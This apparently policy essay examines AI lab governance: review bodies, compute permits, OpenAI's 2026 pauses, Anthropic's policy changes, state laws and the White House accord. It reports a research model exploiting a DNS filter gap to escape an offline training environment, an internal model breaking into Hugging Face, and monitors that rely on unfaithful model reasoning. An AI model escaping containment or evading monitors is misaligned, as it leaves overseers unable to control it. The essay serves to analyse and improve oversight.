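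DeepMind said that it still shared a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. A company is entitled to keep a training method from its rivals, but keeping quiet about a security flaw in a rival's model is harder to defend, because the rival's users stay exposed. The company could protect those users by telling the rival about the flaw privately, without publishing a hostile paper.

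Restricting access can serve both safety and profit. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that when the two companies gave selected security firms more powerful hacking tools, they kept the tools from criminals and also found a way to make money from them. A decision may be sound even if the company profits from it, but reviewers should be able to show that they would have made the same decision without the profit.

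Where the reviewers work matters too. In August 2026, Google was preparing to move a team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported internal concerns that the team would lose independence. The move might give the team more influence across Google, but it would also put people who assess hazards in the same division as the company's lobbyists.

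### Separate reasons for safety and for business

A company could reduce the confusion by recording its safety reasons and its business reasons separately. The review body would write the safety reasons, and a named manager would write the business reasons. Neither could edit what the other wrote. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Result | Safety reason to withhold | Business reason to withhold | Decision |
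|---|---|---|---|
| A way to remove safeguards from several companies' models | Criminals could copy it | None | Warn the companies, wait for fixes, then publish without working code |
| A cheaper way to train models | None found | Rivals would use it | A manager may keep it secret, but not in the name of safety |
| A test that the company's model fails and a rival's passes | None | It would embarrass the company | Publish, unless a manager signs a refusal |
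| A flaw that exposes customers' data | Attackers could use it until engineers fix it | It could reduce sales | Fix it, tell the customers, then publish |

Reviewers who hold back work for safety reasons should name the harm, the exact details to withhold and the event or date that would end the restriction, rather than just calling the work "sensitive". If they can't say what would have to change for them to allow publication, they may be objecting to the subject rather than to a hazard. A lab may keep a method secret for business reasons, but it should never delay a warning to people at risk for those reasons.

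Managers could still disguise a business reason as a safety reason, especially since a safety reason sounds more respectable. An outside member of the review body should therefore sign each safety restriction. Reviewers can also ask whether the company would withhold the same details if the result made its product look good.

The company should publish the number of papers it withholds each year, broken down by reason. Reporting that it withheld 30 papers, six for safety and 24 for business, would give outsiders useful information without revealing dangerous details. If safety restrictions increased suddenly just before a product launch, the board would have reason to ask why.

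Authors should see both sets of reasons and be able to appeal to the board's safety committee. They often have a personal stake in the outcome. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer," and Shevlane notes that corporate labs sometimes consider publications when deciding promotions. A scientist who reports a hazard may lose a paper and a promotion. Companies should give as much credit for work they withhold as for work they publish, or scientists will learn not to report hazards.

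### Keeping the strongest models internal

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* that by November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates.

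Those who thought the problem was fixable had a reason to continue development, but researchers had not yet found a technical solution. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility began in training and that it had already delayed part of the work on a recent model to improve security.

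Anthropic is right about this. Keeping a model internal helps by putting it out of reach of ordinary criminals, but thieves and employees can still misuse it, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that an internal model can also cause harm by itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of leading AI companies at a level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not the most capable governments, whose interest in a model will grow as it becomes more powerful.

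Withholding models from the public also has drawbacks. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand and react to AI, concentrates power in the companies with the best models, and deprives outside researchers of tools that could help with safety. These arguments are weaker when a model could help many people launch serious cyberattacks, but they are a good reason to consider managed access for outside safety researchers before choosing complete secrecy.

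Even when a company doesn't release a model, it will often release the model's results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Publishing a proof like that is harmless, but the same model might find an attack on a cipher that banks use. Some people also want companies to sell business and science products based on internal models, without offering the models themselves. Companies would need to decide what to release separately for each result and product.

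A decision to keep a model internal should go through the same review as any other internal deployment. The record should state who may use the model, for which tasks, and with what permissions. The decision should expire after perhaps six months. The record should also list the safety reasons separately from the business reasons, because a company that uses its best model only for its own research may be both protecting the public and gaining on its rivals.

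## Enforcing a decision when the company wants to ship

When a review body refuses a launch, the product team still has the model, the servers and often an announced date. If the team can release the model without anyone's permission, the refusal is only advice. Approvals need enforcing too, because they usually come with conditions that a busy team can easily put off until after the launch.

Many companies have promised to halt releases or development in some circumstances. Of the 12 frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for release, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had none.

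### What makes a decision binding

The most direct method is to build the decision into the company's computer systems:

1. When the review body approves a project, its staff issue a digital permit. It names the training run or the exact model file, what the team may do with it, and an expiry date.
2. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, checks for a permit before it starts a large run. It ends the job when the permit expires.
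3. The release system makes the same check before it puts a model on servers that customers can reach.
4. An override takes two people from different departments, and the system immediately notifies the board's safety committee.

Small experiments should not need a permit, or researchers will look for ways around the system. The engineers who run the scheduler could still switch off the check, so the security team should keep a log that those engineers can't edit. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a tool of this general type, Control Room, introduced on November 9, 2026 to track and stop AI workloads.

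Software can't check every condition. A company also needs some ordinary management controls.

| Control | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The finance department releases money for computing in stages, after each gate | A team borrows computing time from another project |
| Accountable person | One named executive signs a statement that the team has met every condition | The executive signs without checking |
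| Written record | Each condition has an owner, a deadline and a place for the evidence | Nobody reads it after the launch |
| Escalation | A missed deadline goes to the board's safety committee automatically | The committee meets too rarely to act |

Budget control works best early. If a company plans to spend $200 million on a training run, it could release $20 million for small-scale tests and the rest only after the review body approves the full run. Asking managers at that point not to spend the remaining $180 million is much easier than asking them to abandon a model that has already cost $200 million.

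### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, in its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks, but it had not approved the test. The accounts differ on some points:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft skipped the board's approval. He said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.
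- Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later said that Bing had in fact mixed results from an early version of GPT-4 into small tests. The joint board had not reviewed them beforehand, but approved them afterwards.
- OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms. In 2025 Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that its independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned the test during the meeting.

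Microsoft's first denial may have been an honest mistake. If so, the company had no reliable record of which model its search engine was using, and a joint board can't enforce a rule about releases if nobody can trace them. The later approval doesn't help much either, because a board can't change a test that has already finished.

A company that shares a model with a partner could encrypt it and hand over the key only when the review body approves the use. The contract should also require the partner to report any unapproved test directly to the board's safety committee, so that directors don't have to find out by chance.

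### OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI had paused staff access to an internal model built to work alone for long periods, because the model had behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed. After the Hugging Face break-in that month, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided task by task what could resume.

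OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra on August 7, the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity remained paused until they could move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued, and safety research was among the first work to move to the more secure systems.

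The company's reasons were the break-in, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its internal research. According to Constantin's account of a briefing by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring the model behind the break-in because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller ones that its models behaved as intended and its safeguards worked. It did not say what test result would be enough, so the condition is hard to enforce. Outsiders can't tell whether a run resumed because the evidence arrived or because waiting became too expensive. The technology site TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when the slowdown began or when it expected to resume its normal pace.

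OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, so monitoring $10 million of activity would cost roughly $2 million. The company said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

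OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping work in progress. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a sensible default because the run stops when staff are unsure. However, the rule depends on the monitor, which partly relies on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) noted research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real goals.

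### The halt from September 20 to October 1

On September 20, an OpenAI research model was practicing search tasks on a stored copy of the web, in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the August rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as allowed.

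OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second was right, but detection helps only if someone or something then stops the model. A safety case should therefore include evidence that the shutdown works, such as the results of unannounced drills.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to its incident report, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and outside or internal attackers had tested the system further. It also abandoned the run that had escaped and planned a new one with better alignment training.

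Work resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Other work may have continued for part of that time, because the wider pause came after the decision to stop the first run.

In November OpenAI described a system that stops the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reported. That is much faster than the two and a half hours in September, provided that someone gives the order and it reaches the system. In September a person had known about the problem for most of that time.

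| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | The Hugging Face break-in, Astra's cyber abilities and rapid internal progress | A model's escape from an offline training environment |
| Main work affected | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, the largest planned run, and insecure research jobs | All training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks for some training, with no stated end for the rest | 11 days |
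| Condition for resuming | Better security and more evidence of alignment, with no stated pass mark | A confirmed fix and more attack testing |

### How much the pauses prove

The pauses are good evidence that a leading lab will stop expensive work for safety reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the slowdown of Astra may have been the first public case of a lab slowing a model because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI acted before anyone had reported harm from the model. It later said that pausing its most capable models had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

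But safety was not the only possible motive for pausing. More than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman admitted to TIME that it had made "some missteps," according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). A company in that position might pause to reassure investors, though it would also want to show them growth.

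Competition may even have helped. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. By early September, Fortune was describing training pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but the order of events doesn't prove that one pause caused the other.

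In its August announcements, OpenAI identifies whoever made the decision only as "we". It doesn't say whether the Safety Advisory Group asked for the pause, whether anyone objected, or whether the board's committee had to step in. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first pausing work on it. Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI would stop for six months while a rival took its customers.

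In late September OpenAI also held back a new model, partly over concerns about whether it would stay within its authorization. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process," according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Other experts quoted there made similar points, and one asked for government regulation with enforceable limits.

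### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

A company that doesn't want to stop can also change the rule that requires it to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has gone through several versions since 2023, and the biggest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026.

Version 2.2, the previous text, required a set of safeguards for each capability threshold. If Anthropic couldn't provide them in time, it could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it couldn't do that either, it had to withdraw the model or stop training others like it. Even under this version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without similar ones and created a serious risk for the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

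| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Hold back the model and, if necessary, stop training | No general promise to stop alone; delay if Anthropic leads the race and judges the risk of catastrophe significant |
| Safeguards for the most dangerous models | Anthropic must have them before it continues | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |
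| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors were "blazing ahead." Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. A single company may be unable to achieve some of the protections Anthropic had once expected to adopt, such as security against the most capable governments.

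Chris Painter, METR's policy director, thought the change was understandable but took it as a sign that methods for managing risk were falling behind AI's abilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public false confidence, and withdrawing it openly is better than quietly ignoring it. The regular risk reports are also an improvement. But the old rule was useful because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. The new one applies mainly when Anthropic is ahead, which is when a pause would hurt it least, and its own leaders judge whether it is ahead. If three labs are almost level, each can truthfully say that it isn't ahead, so none has to stop.

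In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter set of safeguards that had to meet that standard. The change may have been reasonable, because it is extremely hard to stop a skilled employee who already has access. But because of the timing, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had corrected a bad rule or relaxed one it was about to break.

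### OpenAI's rewrite since August

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* as its models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, and it wanted to bring its safeguards for training and release together. The existing rules for Critical models had not covered the model that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody had rated it Critical.

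OpenAI changed its practices before it updated its written rules. It imposed stricter monitoring and isolation in August, and was still working on a framework to codify these measures when it published its guidelines for training safety cases on September 28. In November it added the three-stage rules described earlier.

So far these changes have mostly made the rules stricter, and the company still used the old thresholds when it rated Astra. That was right, because if it had rewritten the definition of "Critical" in August, nobody could have known whether better evidence or the launch date had prompted the change.

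During a long rewrite, though, staff have to work out which of several documents applies, and a manager can describe an inconvenient rule as one that will soon disappear. Critics have no final text to assess. The clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones is still a concern.

A company should also specify who can propose changes to its framework and who can refuse them. According to Blockport, the leaders who may propose updates to the separate framework OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Giving safety and security staff this role is sensible. OpenAI assesses that framework at least once a year.

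### A procedure for changing the rules

Anthropic's version 2.2 had a fairly good procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company published the new text and a log of changes before they took effect. But nothing prevented a change from applying to a model that was about to launch. The following procedure would:

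1. The proposer explains the change in writing and lists every model now in training or under review that it could affect.
2. The review body's staff apply the new rule to the last 20 decisions. If any refusal would become an approval, or any condition would disappear, the change counts as a loosening, whatever the proposer calls it.
3. A tightening can take effect at once for every model.
4. A loosening needs a written opinion from the review body, approval from the board's safety committee and 60 days' public notice. It applies only to models that have not yet reached the gate before a large training run.
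5. The company publishes the old and new wording side by side, with the reasons and any dissent.
6. Changes to this procedure must follow the same steps.

In the earlier example of the shop tool, the monitoring caught 85% of simulated thieves when the rule required 95%. A manager may still propose lowering the threshold to 80%, but the shop tool would still have to meet the 95% threshold, and the lower one could apply only to a later model.

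Sometimes a rule is wrong. For example, a test might turn out to count harmless customers as thieves, so that no monitoring system could pass. In that case the safety committee should grant a written exception for one model and leave the threshold unchanged until the normal procedure for revising it is complete. The exception shows that the model did not meet the standard, which a lower threshold would hide.

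This procedure will sometimes delay good changes. It also can't stop a determined board, which could approve looser rules and wait 60 days. But managers would no longer gain anything by proposing looser rules in the week before a launch.

### Protecting staff who object

All these controls depend on people who are willing to report a problem, which can be expensive. Kokotajlo, who described the India test, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped such terms after they became public.

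A company should let employees report concerns confidentially to someone outside their own chain of command, such as an outside member of the board's safety committee. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. In a small team, a manager can often guess who wrote an anonymous report from its contents, so protection from retaliation matters more than anonymity.

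Testers and engineers should be able to attach a dissent to the documents for any review gate, even if they don't sit on the review body. One page is enough, and the reviewers should have to answer it in writing before they decide. This takes little effort and prevents a project lead from making an objection sound harmless by summarizing it.

Retaliation is usually less obvious than a dismissal. A manager can give an employee a poor rating, a smaller raise or duller work. The safety committee should therefore review not only dismissals but also any demotion or forced transfer within a year of an objection, and it should compare objectors' promotion rate with their colleagues'. If the company promotes 30% of comparable staff over three years but only two of 20 objectors, a result that low would occur by chance roughly 4% of the time. That wouldn't prove retaliation, but it would justify asking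 the managers for an explanation.

Pay can discourage people from raising objections even when no one threatens them. If an engineer gets a $40,000 bonus for launching by June 1, an objection that delays the launch past that date costs the engineer $40,000, and the engineer earns nothing for being right. The company could instead pay the same bonus a year later, based on the quality of the work. It should not make the bonus depend on having no reported incidents, because that would give people a reason to hide them.

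Employees and members of the review body who own shares still have a financial interest in shipping, but a company can at least keep individual launch dates out of pay decisions. That includes pay for executives, who have the most power to overrule an objection and would otherwise have the largest bonuses to lose. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to regulators, but an employee shouldn't have to go to a regulator to get a dangerous run stopped the same evening.

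## Outside checks: laws, auditors and agreements between rivals

A company's leaders can weaken any review they set up. An outside rule is harder to weaken because a regulator can enforce it even if the company doesn't want to comply. It can also bind rivals, so a company doesn't fall behind them by being careful.

In the race model described earlier, two labs that race without rules can end up with a 50% chance of disaster. A law that made both take full precautions would cut the risk to zero and double each lab's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5. Both labs would gain from a rule that neither would follow alone, so an executive who asks for regulation while cutting corners may be sincere.

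A rule has this effect only if it requires precautions that cost time. Most of the AI laws now in force require documents instead.

### Three state laws and a European code

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for such models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them.

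The table compares three of these regimes. Its California figures come mainly from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York later replaced its original test for large developers, based on computing costs, with the $500 million revenue threshold described in Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
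|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Mainly large developers, with the same two thresholds | Developers of models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; the code binds only those who sign it |
| What they must produce | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and summaries for the state of risks from internal use | A public safety framework, and registration with the state | A framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office |
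| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audits | None | None | Independent testing, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage serious risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers | The state's general whistleblower law | EU whistleblower rules, plus a promise in the code not to retaliate |
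| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two state laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is also the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Steptoe notes that California's legislators considered requiring audits and a "kill switch" but left both out.

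California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover subjects such as how the company tests for catastrophic risk and protects its models from theft, but the company chooses its own thresholds. New York takes much the same approach.

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) makes a company's voluntary safety promises legally binding. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than bad publicity, but California's attorney general can now take it to court. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, so it could loosen a threshold, launch a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

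The EU code prescribes much more. Signatories must consider the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk, though each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. In most cases, they must bring in independent evaluators. The code usually gives these evaluators at least 20 business days, which is the closest any of these regimes comes to a compulsory delay.

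OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California and EU rules, shows how much discretion those rules leave to the company. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. The framework applies "in some cases" to models used only inside the company, and it calls OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory." An auditor could confirm that OpenAI followed the framework without learning whether a model was safe.

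### Gaps in the state laws

A threshold based on computing power measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. A company that found a more efficient way to train could build a highly capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and California's reporting duties for new frontier models would not apply to it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of these models.

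California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began in an evaluation of hacking ability, so a company's lawyers could argue that it did not have to be reported.

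Fines are also small in the United States. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the same fine equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. A US fine will rarely change a launch decision by itself, but the lawsuit, the publicity and the documents that come out in court might.

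### Hazard rules for private laboratories

US law already controls some hazardous research in private companies. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, any laboratory that holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, whoever funds the work. A drug company that holds anthrax bacteria must follow the same rules as a university. The July 2026 life-science policy is much narrower because it depends mainly on federal funding.

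The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. It works like this:

1. The laboratory registers, names a responsible official, and submits plans for security, containment and emergencies.
2. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the agents.
3. Inspectors visit before registration and at intervals afterward, sometimes without notice.
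4. The laboratory needs advance approval for certain restricted experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.
5. It must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

The government can suspend a registration, and holding a listed agent without one is a crime. In 2007 the CDC stopped all select agent work at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report a worker's infection with *Brucella* bacteria. The university later paid a $1 million fine, but the suspension was probably the greater threat, because a laboratory can't meet deadlines while its work is stopped.

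A law on AI could copy the named official, the unannounced inspections, the approval of particular experiments and the power to suspend work. For example, a company might need an agency's approval before training a model to attack real computer networks.

The list of agents doesn't carry over to AI as well. Inspectors can identify *Brucella* with a laboratory test, but nobody can be sure what a new model can do until someone has tested it, and better tests may find abilities that earlier ones missed. A model is also a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and a company can serve it to millions of customers, far too many for FBI checks. A similar program for AI would have to register companies and large computing facilities, and base its restrictions on what models can do.

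### Evaluators who work inside the company

Inspectors who visit once a year will miss most decisions about a model. An embedded evaluator stays inside the company, with nearly the same access as an employee, and checks whether the company's safety practices work as described.

Anthropic voluntarily committed to this in the fall of 2026, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI started a trial with four outside organizations the same month. Amodei wants Congress to require the practice of every frontier company.

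"Employee-like access" can mean many things, since most employees can't see everything either. To judge a review of dual-use research, an evaluator would need at least:

- the documents for each gate, including dissents and earlier drafts;
- the newest internal models, with their safeguards switched off for testing;
- the logs of training runs and monitoring alerts;
- private conversations with staff, without a manager present.

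Independence is harder to arrange than access for outside evaluators. A company that invites them can usually end the arrangement, and its contract may let it control what they publish. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. After several months of working alongside the company's staff, they may also come to share the staff's view of a deadline.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares Amodei's plan with bank supervision, in which government examiners work on site at large banks. Unlike invited evaluators, these examiners work for an agency that can order changes, and the bank can't dismiss them.

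When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them. An AI evaluator should therefore be able to report concerns to someone who can stop a launch, such as the board's safety committee or a regulator, and who must reply by a set date.

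### Warning the government early

A company that discovers a dangerous ability may be able to protect its own model, but not the power stations or hospitals that someone could attack with a similar one. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a reporting system based loosely on the way security researchers disclose software flaws. It has three roles:

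- Finders discover the ability. They may be AI companies, government testers or independent researchers.
- A coordinator, which would be an office in the US government, receives the reports and decides which ones matter.
- Defenders are agencies and companies that can act on a report, for example by fixing a vulnerable system.

Suppose a company's testers find in March that an unreleased model can break into the control software of water plants. The company sends a report to the coordinator, which passes it to the agencies responsible for cybersecurity and water. The agencies and the company use the same model to find the flaws, and plants install fixes before the launch in June. The system's main purpose is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns what the model can do.

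O'Brien and colleagues also explain why companies might stay silent. There is no agreed definition of a dangerous dual-use capability, and many of the experts they interviewed called existing definitions too vague. A vague duty to report can lead frightened companies to report everything, which would overwhelm the coordinator, or lead others to report nothing because they aren't sure the law protects them. Companies might also stay silent for competitive reasons, because a report reveals how advanced an unreleased model is and might prompt the government to delay it.

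The plan is out of date in one important respect, because it built on reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also covers only US companies, law and agencies, but a flaw in water-plant software may affect plants worldwide.

A company can carry out part of the plan without Congress. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write a response plan for dangerous capabilities, get to know the relevant agencies in advance, and set up a way for independent researchers to report what they find. A team that makes a discovery two weeks before a launch will then already know whom to contact.

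### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment.
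2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This structure is sensible and covers training as well as release. The route from the auditor to the board is especially useful, because managers can't ignore a bad report without the board knowing. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

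The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will eventually turn its measures into law. Even now, if a manager wants to cancel an outside audit to save time, the company's review body can point out that the company promised the president it would have one.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei wants a law with real enforcement. In June 2026 he called for compulsory testing and for the government to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 he published five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

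- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test each model. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. The waiting period described earlier is one way to do this.
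- The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

Amodei earlier suggested either limiting the computing power companies spend on capabilities research or blocking models that reach a dangerous level without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second method because it rewards safety work, according to Parekh, who points out that combining capability thresholds with the power to block training would come close to a license to train.

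Giving an agency the power to refuse a training run would change a company's internal review more than anything in the state laws. A product manager would gain little by pressuring the company's own reviewers, because the agency would reject weak evidence at the next stage. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process so that officials can't make secret or arbitrary decisions. The power would need such limits because a government could use it to punish a company it disliked.

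Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. But according to Stanton, he argues that self-regulation can't be a complete solution, because a single company that didn't regulate itself could endanger everyone.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his plan has met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate. A company planning its 2027 reviews shouldn't assume that such a law will be enacted.

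### OpenAI's limit and Kaplan's reply

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty.

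It did propose a measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. Researchers usually work with the loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct word. In this example the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so the two contain the same information, and lower is better for both.

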